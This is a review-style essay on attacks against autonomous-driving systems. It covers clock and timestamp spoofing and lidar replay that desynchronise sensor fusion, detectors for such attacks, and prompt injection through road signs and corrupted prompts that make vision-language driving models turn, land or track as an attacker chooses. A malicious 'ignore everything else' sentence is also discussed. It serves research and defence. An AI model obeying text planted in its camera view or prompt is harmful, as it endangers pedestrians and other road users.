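Consider again the vehicle travelling at 10 m/s towards a car stopped 20 m ahead. KITTI's lidar scans ten times per second, so the vehicle covers 1 m between scans, and the previous scan shows the stopped car at 21 m. A perfect detector given that scan would draw its box 1 m too far away. If the car is 4 m long, the detected box and the true box share 3 m of the 5 m they cover together, so

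IoU = 3/5 = 0.6

KITTI's usual overlap threshold for cars is 0.7. The detection therefore counts as a false object and the real car as missed, even though the detection is correct for the data the detector received. Solving (4 − s)/(4 + s) = 0.7 gives 0.71 m as the largest shift s that would still pass. At ten scans per second, a car with a relative speed of just over 7 m/s moves farther than that between scans. With a threshold of 0.5, the shifted box would count as correct. Shahriar and colleagues do not state which threshold they used.

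Software that corrects for the vehicle's movement would not remove this shift, because it relies on the same false timestamps. The shift also grows with speed. *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* notes that at 30 m/s, a lidar scanning 20 times per second moves 1.5 m during each sweep.

A lidar-only detector tested on the same delayed scans would show how much of the loss comes from old positions alone. Shahriar and colleagues did not report such a control, but their tests with both streams delayed serve a similar purpose. If camera and lidar are equally late, their data still agree, so the model should detect the old scene about as well as a current one. Any large loss must then come mostly from comparing old positions with new labels.

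BEVFusion's average precision for cars fell to 9.6 when both streams were one frame late, but was 30.5 when only the lidar was late, so the current camera images evidently preserved a substantial share of the correct detections. The patches that hid objects from BEVFusion also showed that it uses the camera when the two sensors disagree. In MVX-Net, delaying both streams had almost the same effect as delaying only the lidar. The evidence that lidar dominates is therefore stronger for MVX-Net than for BEVFusion.

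The two models probably also faced quite different delays. The nuScenes lidar scans 20 times per second, but the dataset is labelled only twice per second, and the paper does not say which interval counts as one frame. The scores are more consistent with the longer one. nuScenes averages its scores over four limits on the distance between predicted and labelled centres: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. In a twentieth of a second, a car would have to move at more than 40 m/s relative to the vehicle to exceed the 2 m limit, so average precision could hardly fall from 88.8 to 9.6. In half a second, a relative speed of 10 m/s produces a shift of 5 m, beyond all four limits.

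A steep fall in average precision is also a poor measure of the danger on the road. In the scene with the stopped car, a constant delay of 0.1 seconds acts much like 0.1 seconds of extra reaction time, and adds about 1 m to the stopping distance at 10 m/s. A delay of half a second adds 5 m. Mismatched frames may cause other errors, such as missed objects, but average precision does not distinguish these from boxes that are merely out of date.

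### Tracking and delayed camera images

Tracking, by contrast, seems to depend more on the camera. Shahriar and colleagues tested MMF-JDT, a model that detects and tracks objects jointly, on cars in KITTI. A three-frame camera delay caused a 73% drop in multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), a score that falls when the tracker misses objects, reports false ones or confuses their identities. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the camera matters more for tracking because image texture helps to recognise the same car from one frame to the next.

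Delaying both streams by the same five frames lowered MOTA by only 1.4%. Random delays of up to five frames in each stream lowered it by 60.5%, because they also disrupted the order of the frames.

The 1.4% loss is surprisingly small, because a car can move several metres relative to the vehicle in the half second that five KITTI frames last, and a much shorter delay severely reduced the detection scores. The paper does not explain the difference. The tracking evaluation may have matched objects more loosely or compared the output with labels of the same age. Until this is clear, the two experiments do not establish that detection relies on lidar and tracking on cameras, since the results may partly reflect different ways of scoring old positions.

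### A false clock in a test network

Shahriar and colleagues built a small automotive Ethernet network to show that an attacker could cause such delays. Three Raspberry Pi computers acted as the camera, the lidar and the fusion computer, using KITTI recordings instead of live sensors. A fourth, the attacker, sent no sensor data. It became the reference clock by advertising a better clock than the others, then repeatedly set the shared time back.

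The camera and lidar data were mismatched because of how the computers recovered after each backward clock step; moving every clock by the same amount would in itself have left the pairs intact. After each step, the camera and lidar computers stopped sending until their clocks had caught up with their last timestamps, so measurements taken at clearly different times had timestamps close together. The two computers also resumed at slightly different times, so the synchroniser accepted pairs whose true capture times were farther apart than its tolerance allowed.

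In another run, the attacker gave current lidar scans false timestamps directly, and the synchroniser again paired the wrong frames. Shahriar and colleagues report the resulting time gaps for both attacks. The detection scores come from separate experiments with recorded data, so no single test both falsified the clock and measured the loss of accuracy. A monitoring program might also notice the repeated pauses in the clock attack fairly easily.

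### Collisions in Autoware

The third attack impersonates a sensor. In a simulation with the complete Autoware driving system on a map of Tokyo's Nishishinjuku district, the attacker recorded messages from three simulated lidars and resent them with current timestamps. In one scenario, Autoware missed an oncoming truck at an intersection and collided with it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed.

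Autoware estimates the vehicle's position partly by matching lidar data to a map, so old scans also made this estimate drift, and the vehicle hit a kerb. Shahriar and colleagues describe these cases individually and do not give the number of runs or a success rate.

Unlike the dataset experiments, these simulations include steering and braking, but they do not test camera-lidar fusion for detecting obstacles. Autoware's perception in this set-up relied mainly on lidar, and the simulated vehicle used its camera to recognise traffic lights. The collision shows that old scans are dangerous in a lidar-led system, but it does not show whether a camera with a clear view of the truck could have prevented it.

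Nobody has yet tested DejaVu on a real vehicle. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise and irregular network delays could make precise timing harder for the attacker, and that their offline recordings have lower frame rates than many live systems. Irregular delays might also make the attack harder to distinguish from normal operation.

### Signed timestamps and freshness checks

Cryptography can protect a timestamp if it covers the data and the time together. In a typical design, the sensor's computer adds a counter n to each message and computes a message authentication code,

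code = MAC_K(data, t, n)

where t is the timestamp and K is a secret key shared with the fusion computer. The fusion computer repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed the time on an old scan, the codes differ and it rejects the message. If someone sends the scan again unchanged, its counter is no higher than the last one accepted, so the message fails a freshness check.

This would stop an impostor who lacks the key, but not an attacker who controls the lidar's computer, because that computer can produce valid codes for false times. If the reference clock is false, even an uncompromised sensor will sign the wrong time. Shahriar and colleagues therefore suggest creating timestamps in hardware close to the sensor and having vehicles compare several time sources, such as the network clock, satellite time and a local clock.

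ROS 2 also has optional security functions that authenticate programs and restrict which of them may publish a given sensor's data. Turning them on would make the impersonation in the Autoware test considerably harder, but a sensor's own computer, if compromised, would still have permission to publish. Similarly, authenticating clock messages can exclude an impostor clock, but it would not catch a device that only delays genuine messages, because their contents remain valid.

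Shahriar and colleagues propose signed timestamps, freshness counters and multiple time sources without testing any of them. They also suggest that a vehicle slow down or leave more space when its sensor streams appear out of sync. They note that these defenses would add overhead, but do not measure it on a network carrying full camera and lidar streams.

### AION, a detector for misaligned streams

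The only defences with published results from this group detect misalignment from the content of the data. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, introduced a detector called AION, which does not need trustworthy timestamps. A neural network turns each camera frame and each lidar scan into a vector of 256 numbers. Training makes vectors from the same moment similar and vectors from different moments dissimilar. The penalty for similarity between frames i and j has the weight

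λ = tanh(|i − j| / c)

where c sets how quickly the weight grows with the time between the frames. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so the network may give them fairly similar vectors.

While the vehicle is driving, AION compares recent camera vectors with recent lidar vectors. It uses dynamic time warping, a method for aligning two sequences that may run at different speeds, to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. In normal operation, each frame matches the scan from the same moment. If one stream is late, the best pairing shifts or its total similarity falls, and either change raises the anomaly score.

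Shahriar and colleagues tested seven kinds of misalignment and reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked sequence gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows four of the seven attacks.

| Attack | KITTI, lidar only | KITTI, both streams | nuScenes, lidar only | nuScenes, both streams |
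|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one frozen frame | 0.969 | 0.127 | 0.978 | 0.098 |
| Reversing the order of frames | 0.943 | 0.522 | 0.955 | 0.510 |
| Inserting random old frames | 0.953 | 0.909 | 0.958 | 0.939 |
| Gradually increasing the delay | 0.936 | 0.933 | 0.950 | 0.943 |

AION works well when only one stream is late, but it fails when an attacker freezes both together. The streams then agree perfectly, so the attack looks more normal than ordinary driving. The abstract's average of 0.9195 for "most" attacks on both streams excludes frozen and reversed frames, and including them lowers it to 0.75.

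A constant delay of both streams, which caused BEVFusion's largest loss in the earlier experiments, would probably also go undetected, because comparing camera with lidar data cannot reveal that both are equally old. The AION paper suggests adding motion sensors and other vehicle data, which could show that the vehicle is moving while the scene stands still.

A simpler detector in the DejaVu paper reached 0.968 on KITTI and 0.985 on nuScenes against constant attacks on both streams. Shahriar and colleagues write that these attacks reduced the similarity between camera and lidar, so the two streams were evidently out of step. The result therefore does not show that the detector can catch two streams delayed by the same amount.

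A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many attacks at a usable alarm threshold. When Shahriar and colleagues limited false alarms to less than 1% of sequences, AION detected 25% to 49% of the attacked sequences on nuScenes and 3% to 71% on KITTI when only one stream was late. At ten checks per second, a false alarm rate of 1% would still produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average. An attack usually lasts for many checks, so AION may catch it eventually, but the paper does not report how long this takes.

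One of these preliminary figures conflicts with the main results. AION reportedly detected every KITTI sequence in which both streams were reversed, while keeping false alarms below 1%. Those rates would require an AUROC of at least 0.99, but the reported value is 0.522. The two figures may come from different scoring methods or samples.

AION took 3.26 milliseconds per check on an older graphics card, a small part of the 50 to 100 milliseconds available per frame. A simple check for irregular intervals between timestamps did worse than AION, often with an AUROC below 0.8 on KITTI and below 0.7 on nuScenes. In a small test network, AION's anomaly score rose during an attack on the shared clock and fell afterwards.

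### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicles in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system and must prove that each vehicle type is protected against cyber risks, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a British government page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, lists passenger cars, goods vehicles and some trailers among the vehicles it covers.

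UN R155's requirements are goal-based. According to VicOne's *What is UN R155?*, an annex lists 69 attack vectors or risks that manufacturers must consider, and its threats to a car's internal communication include false messages and injected code. GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a database of vehicle rules, records that an amendment in force since January 2024 improved the regulation's explanations and examples of spoofing threats.

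Impersonating a lidar on the internal network falls within this concern. But a goal-based rule lets the manufacturer choose the protection, as long as it justifies that choice to the approval authority. Approval therefore doesn't show whether a vehicle signs its sensor timestamps, authenticates its clock or would detect that camera and lidar data are equally out of date.

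## Road signs that a driving model obeys as commands

A vehicle that relies on a vision-language model (VLM) can make a dangerous decision even when its cameras work properly and the model recognises everything on the road. The model reads text in the camera images and has to follow some of it, such as a stop sign or a notice about a closed lane. If an attacker puts up a sign and the model follows it, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection without touching the vehicle or its software.

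In *CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs on a driving system, two drone systems and a small robotic car. Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine.

Simply holding up a sign with a command on it often fails. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, OpenAI's GPT-4o ignored two differently worded signs telling the vehicle to go on, and correctly chose to stop. When the researchers changed only the colours of one sign, the model chose to proceed.

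### Searching for the words and their appearance

The attacker can't predict exactly which image the vehicle's camera will take, so a useful sign has to work in many views of a scene. Burbano and colleagues therefore look for the sign that maximises

Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = yᵢ ]

Here f is the target model, p its normal text prompt and Iᵢ one of the training images. The function g inserts a sign with wording and appearance π, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. Each image adds 1 to the total if the model gives that answer. The attack is black-box, but Burbano and colleagues assume the attacker can query the model and knows its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

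An attacker without the model's parameters has no gradient to follow. Phrases also have no natural order, so a search can't move in small steps from one to the next. The first stage looks only for promising wording. A second language model proposes a short phrase, and software adds it to the training images in plain, high-contrast lettering. The second model receives the target's answers and proposes a different phrase. This process builds a dictionary of phrases, which the researchers limited to ten entries to reduce the number of queries.

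The next stage uses the cross-entropy method to search the dictionary and the sign's colours together. It starts by giving every region of the search space the same probability, then tries a sample of signs and keeps the best ones. In the simplest version, each region's new probability is its share of those best signs. For example, if four colour ranges start at 25% each and 6 of the 10 best signs come from one range, that range's probability rises to 60% for the next round.

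A sign's wording matters most in whether a driving model obeys it, according to *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), UC Santa Cruz's own account of the study. The sign's appearance can still determine whether it works, and the researchers do not yet know why.

### A left turn despite the pedestrians

For the driving test, Burbano and colleagues put DriveLM's chain of questions to two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 (8 billion parameters), rather than using the trained DriveLM model. Each model received six camera images from nuScenes, answered the questions and then chose an action for the vehicle.

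In one scene, people are crossing the road near the vehicle. Without an attack, GPT-4o chose to stop and gave the risk of a collision as one of its reasons. The researchers then inserted a sign with an instruction to turn left. The model still identified the pedestrians, other vehicles and traffic signals, but it chose to turn left, which was unsafe because people were crossing.

Here the model had the correct evidence and acted against it, whereas a printed patch makes a detector miss a pedestrian. The failure resembles modality dominance, although the sign and the pedestrians both reached the model through the cameras. GPT-4o's explanation was that the traffic signal and road markings made a left turn appropriate. Anyone who read only that explanation could easily mistake the turn for a normal response to a traffic light.

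### Success rates for driving, landing and tracking

In the landing task, a drone has to choose the safer of two rooftops, and the attacker puts a sign on the dangerous one. The tracking task uses CloudTrack, in which an object detector finds cars in a drone's camera image and a VLM selects the one that matches a description. The attacker labels a civilian car so that the VLM misidentifies it as a particular police car. An attack succeeds if the model gives the answer the attacker wants.

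The table compares CHAI with SceneTAP, an earlier method that generates text for one image at a time without refining it. The "no sign" column shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer when no sign was present. The search did not use the new images.

| Task | Model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
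| Driving | InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Aerial tracking | InternVL | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

Two of the study's best-known figures, 68.1% for landing and 95.5% for tracking, come from an earlier version of the paper. The current version repeats them in its introduction, but its results table lists 72.8% and 92.0%. The driving figure of 81.8% is the same in both versions. SceneTAP's result for tracking with InternVL changed much more, from 82.5% to 42.5%, which makes CHAI's advantage look far larger.

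InternVL seems to resist the driving attack better than GPT-4o, but it was also less reliable without a sign. The sign raised the rate of attacker-chosen answers by 76 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 25 for InternVL. On new images, InternVL gave the attacker's answer in 33.1% of cases without a sign and 51.3% with one, with a reported spread of about 15 points around each figure. The evidence that the driving attack works on InternVL is therefore fairly weak. In the tracking task, InternVL was as vulnerable as GPT-4o on the images used for the search.

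When Burbano and colleagues optimised a separate landing sign for each image, GPT-4o's rate rose to 84.4% on those images but fell to 48.4% on new ones. Optimising one sign for several images at once made it more reusable, with a rate of about 71% on new images.

The three tasks together used only a little over a hundred images. The researchers also chose driving scenes in which a wrong command could cause a collision, so the 81.8% is not an estimate of how often a sign would work on an ordinary street.

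### Other languages, a real stop sign and rain

Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also made GPT-4o turn left in the driving scene, so an attacker could use a language that few bystanders read. These were individual examples, and Burbano and colleagues do not give success rates by language.

In another example, GPT-4o recommended stopping when a real stop sign was the only sign in the scene, but turning left when the attacker's sign was there too. In simulated rain, the attack's success rate was between 62.5% and about 80% for landing and tracking, but the rain results do not include driving.

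The researchers also tried a conventional adversarial patch in the landing task, against a third model, LLaVA. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded in 10% of cases, and one covering 64% succeeded in 40%. These results can't be compared directly with CHAI's because the target models differ, but readable text seems to be the more practical way to attack a VLM.

### A robotic car and a simulated drone

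For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues printed signs and placed them in a university hallway, either on another small vehicle or beside the robotic car's path. They photographed the signs with the car's front camera under different lighting and from different positions, then asked the models what the car should do.

GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the other vehicle and 92.5% when it was beside the path, compared with 4.3% without a sign. InternVL's rates were 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively, compared with 17.4% without a sign.

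In one case, GPT-4o's output included a warning that the car could hit a wall or another object if it moved forward, but still gave a command to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. UC Santa Cruz describes the car as driving autonomously and says the signs overrode its navigation. However, the success rates are based on the models' answers to photographs, not on collisions.

In the drone test, the model's decision also determined where the simulated drone landed. One of two neighbouring roofs was clear and the other was covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof, but when a sign on the other roof declared it safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. This is higher than the rate for still images, but the runs repeated one flight path over the same two roofs, so they are weak evidence about other places.

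### Choosing the text without querying the target

CHAI's attacker needs access to the target model or a copy of it. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assume an attacker who can't query the system and doesn't know what its user has asked. The attacker does know the system's name, which matters a great deal.

In a small trial, Ling and colleagues told four models that their name was Nova and asked them to count the stop lights in an image. The image also contained a written instruction to give a different answer. Two models obeyed when the instruction named nobody, none obeyed when it was addressed to someone called Bob, and all four obeyed when it was addressed to Nova. A carmaker could give its model a name that outsiders don't know, although the researchers did not test this as a defence.

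To choose the text, a language model first writes about a hundred candidate phrases. Software puts each phrase on an everyday object in various images, and a stand-in model, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, tries to read it back. The score for a phrase is

L = −(1/K) Σⱼ Σ_b log pⱼ(x_b | x₁, …, x_{b−1})

where K is the number of images and pⱼ is the probability that the stand-in model assigns to the correct token x_b in image j, given the tokens before it. A low score means that the phrase is easy to read. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of five tokens, the score is 0.53. At 0.5 each, it is 3.47. Longer phrases tend to score worse because the penalties add up.

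This score measures legibility and doesn't test whether a model will obey, but phrases with lower scores tended to succeed more often when Ling and colleagues tried them on ten models or model versions, including the stand-in itself. A second stand-in, the image model CLIP, helps choose where to put the object by estimating which parts of the scene will receive the most attention.

Ling and colleagues report success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation, but 13 of the 60 rates in their table are below 70%. The table covers ten models, each tested in six combinations of task and environment. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate never exceeded 35%. In navigation through a simulated city, the task closest to driving, eight of the ten models had rates of at least 73%.

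The definition of success is also broad, since an attempt counts if the response contains the attacker's target word. An attempt would therefore count as a success even if the model quoted the sign and refused to follow it. The results tables do not show how often the word appeared without an attack. CHAI's comparison with unaltered scenes is more informative on this point.

### Five metres from a ground vehicle

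Ling and colleagues then put printed text in front of a small ground vehicle that sent its camera images to a server. A VLM on the server chose from a short list of commands, such as stop, turn or move forward. Success rates for six models ranged from 80% to 98%, and from 55% to 97% at night.

The effect depended heavily on distance. The rates were 81% to 99% at 1 m, but only 5% to 36% at 5 m. They were also no higher than 31% at a viewing angle of 60 degrees, although Ling and colleagues describe the attack as highly robust to viewing angle.

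A larger sign would work from farther away. In simulation, most models were still vulnerable when the object carrying the text filled 9% of the image, but few were vulnerable at 3%. For a camera with an image of 1,600 by 900 pixels and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a square sign 0.75 m wide must be 2.8 m away to fill 5% of the image, and a sign 2 m wide must be 7.5 m away. These distances are only a rough guide, because a sharper camera could make smaller text readable. They suggest that the attack is easiest against a vehicle that is waiting or moving slowly, as in CHAI's crossing scene.

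The language of the text made a large difference for most models. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 95% of the time with English text and 87% or 88% of the time with Chinese, French and Spanish. For GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate was 98% in English and at most 24% in the other three languages. CHAI's foreign-language examples all used GPT-4o, which may be unusually easy to attack this way.

### Lidar, planners and emergency braking

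None of these tests placed a sign in front of a complete road vehicle. The table lists the safeguards present in each test and what its success rate measures.

| Test | Input to the model | Lidar | Separate planner or safety check | Emergency braking | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, driving | recorded camera images | no | no | no | chosen action |
| CHAI, landing (still images) | simulated camera image | no | no | not applicable | chosen roof |
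| CHAI, landing (in flight) | simulated camera images | none described | none described | not applicable | roof where the drone lands |
| CHAI, aerial tracking | simulated camera image and detected cars | no | no | not applicable | chosen car |
| CHAI, robotic car | photographs from the car | none described | none described | none described | chosen action |
| Physical Prompt Injection Attack, simulation | simulated camera images | none described | none described | not applicable | target word in response |
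| Physical Prompt Injection Attack, ground vehicle | live camera images | none described | none described | none described | target word in response |

A lidar detector doesn't interpret text, so the sign in CHAI's driving scene would not make it miss the pedestrians. If a separate planner or emergency brake could override the VLM, the vehicle would probably stop. But a collision check would accept a harmful command if the path is clear, so a sign could still send the vehicle the wrong way down an empty one-way street or make it stop in a traffic lane.

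A system could also act only after the model gives the same answer several times. If answers to successive images were independent, an attack with a success rate of 81.8% would succeed three times in a row only 55% of the time. The answers are unlikely to be independent, because the same sign stays in view. The simulated drone landed on the wrong roof in most runs even as its view of the sign changed.

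### Replies from industry and newer driving models

The researchers present CHAI mainly as a warning about future systems. Alvaro Cardenas, a professor who co-led the study, told UC Santa Cruz that he expects VLMs to play a major role in robots and other embodied AI. His group plans to study how to authenticate written instructions and check them against a robot's mission.

Companies see less danger for vehicles now on the road. For *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, an article for the car website The Drive, Ismail (2026) asked several people in the industry about the attack. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, said the attack would matter only if a vehicle relied solely on a vision-language-action model (VLA) for sensing and control. It said its own system combines several models with mathematically provable safety limits. An unnamed source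 at a self-driving company said no production car yet leaves its driving entirely to a VLM.

Mobileye has a commercial interest in this answer, but the tests support part of it, because none of them included such checks. Its example of a safeguard is a majority vote among camera, radar and lidar on whether to brake. That helps when all three can detect the same obstacle. Radar and lidar don't provide comparable evidence about what a written sign means, so they can't outvote the camera on whether a road is closed or a detour is genuine. *The Drive*'s article also describes how Mobileye compares a new sign with the behaviour of other vehicles, which is one of several possible ways to judge the sign's relevance. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) studies the same problem, which it calls "trust boundary confusion".

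A VLM can influence a vehicle without controlling it alone. Waymo's, for example, works alongside a sensor fusion encoder. The VLM's influence is easier to trace in Nvidia's Alpamayo. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part that produces the trajectory has access to both the written reasoning and the stored values for the model's whole input, including the images. Text on a sign could therefore affect the trajectory even if the written reasoning never mentioned it.

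The possibility that a driving model obeys road signs as commands needs a direct test, because CHAI and the Physical Prompt Injection Attack both used general-purpose models from 2024 or earlier. A model trained specifically on driving might have learned to ignore handwritten or misplaced signs, or it might follow road signs more readily than a general model does. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tests driving models that write out their reasoning, but it alters their text instructions and leaves the camera images unchanged.

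## Altered instructions and reasoning in language-driven vehicles

The signs in CHAI reached the driving model through its cameras, but such a model also receives text directly as instructions. These may come from people or navigation software, as in the *LMDrive* (2023) dataset, and the vehicle's own software adds a standing prompt that describes the task.

An attacker could alter this text with a false voice command, a malicious navigation app or a compromised online service. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes an attack on the connection between a robot and a remote language model. The attacker can change what the robot sends or the commands that come back. If the commands are changed, even a model that resists every misleading prompt offers no protection.

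### Typing errors in Alpamayo's prompt

The main test of this channel in driving models is *ReasonBreak*, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Qualcomm published in May 2026. They attacked two versions of Nvidia's reasoning VLA, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. Version 1.5 had extra training with reinforcement learning.

The attacker could change capitalization, scramble words and introduce wrong characters, but could not add a new command. Errors like these also happen by accident, for instance in speech recognition. In the main tests, the researchers altered the models' standard 29-token prompt. The results therefore show how the models respond to a damaged routine prompt, not to a passenger's dangerous request.

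In the first experiment, the researchers tried up to 100 random variants of the prompt on each of 195 recorded scenes. A second language model compared the new reasoning with the original. The table shows the share of scenes in which at least one variant had the stated effect.

| Effect | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning names a different object | 76.5% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning places the object differently relative to the vehicle | 88.9% | 62.6% |
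| Reasoning implies a different risk | 85.0% | 52.0% |
| Reasoning plans a different action | 83.2% | 42.9% |
| Reasoning is at least twice as long | 24.8% | 10.2% |
| No reasoning at all | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| Trajectory error grows by more than 1 m | 33.6% | 11.5% |

With so many attempts per scene, 63% of scenes would count as vulnerable even if each variant had only a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent. *ReasonBreak* also compared each variant with a single output from the correct prompt. If the model's answers vary from run to run, some of the successes are ordinary variation. Repeating the correct prompt 100 times would have shown how many, but the paper reports no such control for the recorded scenes.

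Changes in its reasoning did not make Alpamayo 1 drive more dangerously. In the scenes where its reasoning changed overall, 7.7% of the predicted paths led to a collision, slightly fewer than without the attack. Where the trajectory attack succeeded, the collision rate rose from 9.8% to 15.6%. For Alpamayo 1.5, the rate rose from zero to 10.7%, but the attack succeeded in only about 22 scenes, so this may amount to two or three collisions. Collisions should also increase somewhat in scenes selected because the trajectory got worse.

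Longer reasoning also does harm by delaying the trajectory, because the time the model needs grows with the number of tokens it writes.

### Damaged prompts in a running simulation

In the second experiment, the models drove through 50 clips in AlpaSim, Nvidia's driving simulator. Each call to the model used one randomly damaged prompt; the attacker no longer searched for an effective variant. The vehicle's resulting movement determined the next camera images.

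Alpamayo 1 strayed from its route in 72% of clips and Alpamayo 1.5 in 48%. A clip counted if the car was on average more than half a metre farther from the recorded position than in an undisturbed run, for at least four steps in a row. With a limit of 3 m, the rates were 32% and 20%. A half-metre deviation can matter beside a parked car but is often harmless on an empty road.

*ReasonBreak*'s main text reports success rates of 48% to 62% for changing Alpamayo 1's reasoning in the simulator. An appendix reports 78% to 90% for what appear to be the same settings, and the paper does not explain the difference. The abstract's 89% figure for reasoning comes from the recorded scenes with up to 100 attempts, although the abstract's wording can easily be read as describing the simulator.

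The attacks had a modest effect on safety in absolute terms. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added three or four collisions. Cars that left their lane or the road both with and without an attack did so 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier when attacked. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road in normal operation, and some attacks reduced the number of times it did so. The experiment shows that damaged text can lead to a crash, but there were too few incidents to estimate reliably how often.

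Correctly spelled malicious prompts had little effect on the model. Its average trajectory error was 0.84 to 0.88 m with these prompts, compared with 0.93 m with the neutral prompt. Corrupting the spelling of malicious prompts disrupted the model about as much as corrupting neutral ones, so spelling affected its performance more than meaning did.

Longer prompts were easier to attack. Attacks on the trajectory succeeded 15% of the time with 12-token prompts and 53% with 51-token prompts. Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts navigation commands, and damaging those changed the trajectory in 12.4% of recorded scenes, about the same as damaging the main prompt. This is the closest *ReasonBreak* comes to testing a faulty navigation app, but it covers typing errors in the commands, not false routes.

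### Whether the reasoning causes the trajectory

*ReasonBreak* found only a weak correlation between changes in the reasoning and changes in the trajectory. A correlation cannot show whether one causes the other, because a damaged prompt can affect both separately. A better test is to rewrite only the reasoning and see whether the trajectory changes.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving VLAs, including both Alpamayo models. They might replace a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one stating that the road is clear, then let the model produce its trajectory. Any rewording can shift the output a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

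Δ = D(a_changed, a_original) − D(a_paraphrase, a_original)

Each a is a trajectory, and D is the distance between two trajectories. If the false sentence moves the path by 0.5 m and the paraphrase moves it by 0.4 m, only 0.1 m is due to the change in meaning.

Changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras, across models and datasets. But blanking the cameras is a drastic change. If it moved the path by 10 m, an effect one-twentieth as large would still move it by half a metre.

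*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link between reasoning and trajectory. It inserted reasoning that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene, and the trajectories were nearly identical as long as the model had either camera images or the vehicle's recent motion. The reasoning had no measurable influence in Alpamayo 1.5. In OpenREAD, another driving VLA, it had a slight influence once the images were removed.

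The earlier study *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared models trained with different information left out. Omitting the written reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, while omitting the vehicle's motion and navigation data lowered them considerably. This shows what the models learned to depend on, but the study did not test how altering a trained model's reasoning affects its planning.

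Together, these experiments make it likely that the reasoning in current driving VLAs mostly accompanies the trajectory rather than determining it. A damaged prompt can also affect the trajectory directly, because Alpamayo's trajectory decoder has access to the prompt as well as the explanation. The high success rates against reasoning in *ReasonBreak* then mostly reflect attacks on the explanation, which would still mislead an engineer or a safety monitor that relies on it.

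The link between a model's written reasoning and its actions may be stronger outside driving. *ReasonBreak* cites TRAP, a 2026 attack on robot arms in which manipulated reasoning did influence the robot's actions. If developers succeed in making driving models' actions follow from their written reasoning, an attacker who can change that reasoning will gain more control over the vehicle.

### One sentence against camera, lidar and radar

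Alpamayo has no lidar input, so these tests do not show whether distance measurements would limit the damage. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tests a single model that takes camera images, lidar, radar and text. It converts the lidar and radar points into top-down images and passes them to a VLM with the camera images and the prompt. The VLM then writes the trajectory as text.

The researchers altered the prompt in five ways on 5,689 nuScenes frames. The malicious version included one fixed sentence telling the model to ignore everything else and reply with a nonsense word. The table compares the full model with a camera-only version. Position error is the average distance from the recorded path over three seconds. Both position error and collision rate exclude frames without a valid trajectory.

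| Change to the prompt | Invalid outputs, all sensors | Position error, all sensors | Collision rate, all sensors | Invalid outputs, camera only | Collision rate, camera only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.39 m | 0.14% | 0 | 0.18% |
| Wrong characters | 0 | 0.42 m | 0.16% | 0 | 0.17% |
| Missing words | 0 | 1.35 m | 0.63% | 0 | 1.10% |
| Driver's command added | 0 | 0.43 m | 0.23% | 1 | 0.28% |
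| Passengers' conversation added | 0 | 0.44 m | 0.15% | 7 | 0.20% |
| Malicious sentence added | 2,916 | 0.40 m | 0.10% | 2,784 | 0.27% |

The malicious sentence left the full model without a valid trajectory in 51% of frames. All three sensors still showed the road correctly, so this is modality dominance, with the text overriding the sensor data. Adding lidar and radar did not reduce the failure rate, which was 49% for the camera-only model.

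But in these failures the model gave no answer rather than a dangerous path. Software can easily detect a reply without coordinates and switch to a backup planner or a controlled stop. Without a backup, a vehicle at speed has no plan, and Liao and colleagues did not simulate what happens next. In the frames where the full model did answer, it drove about as well as before.

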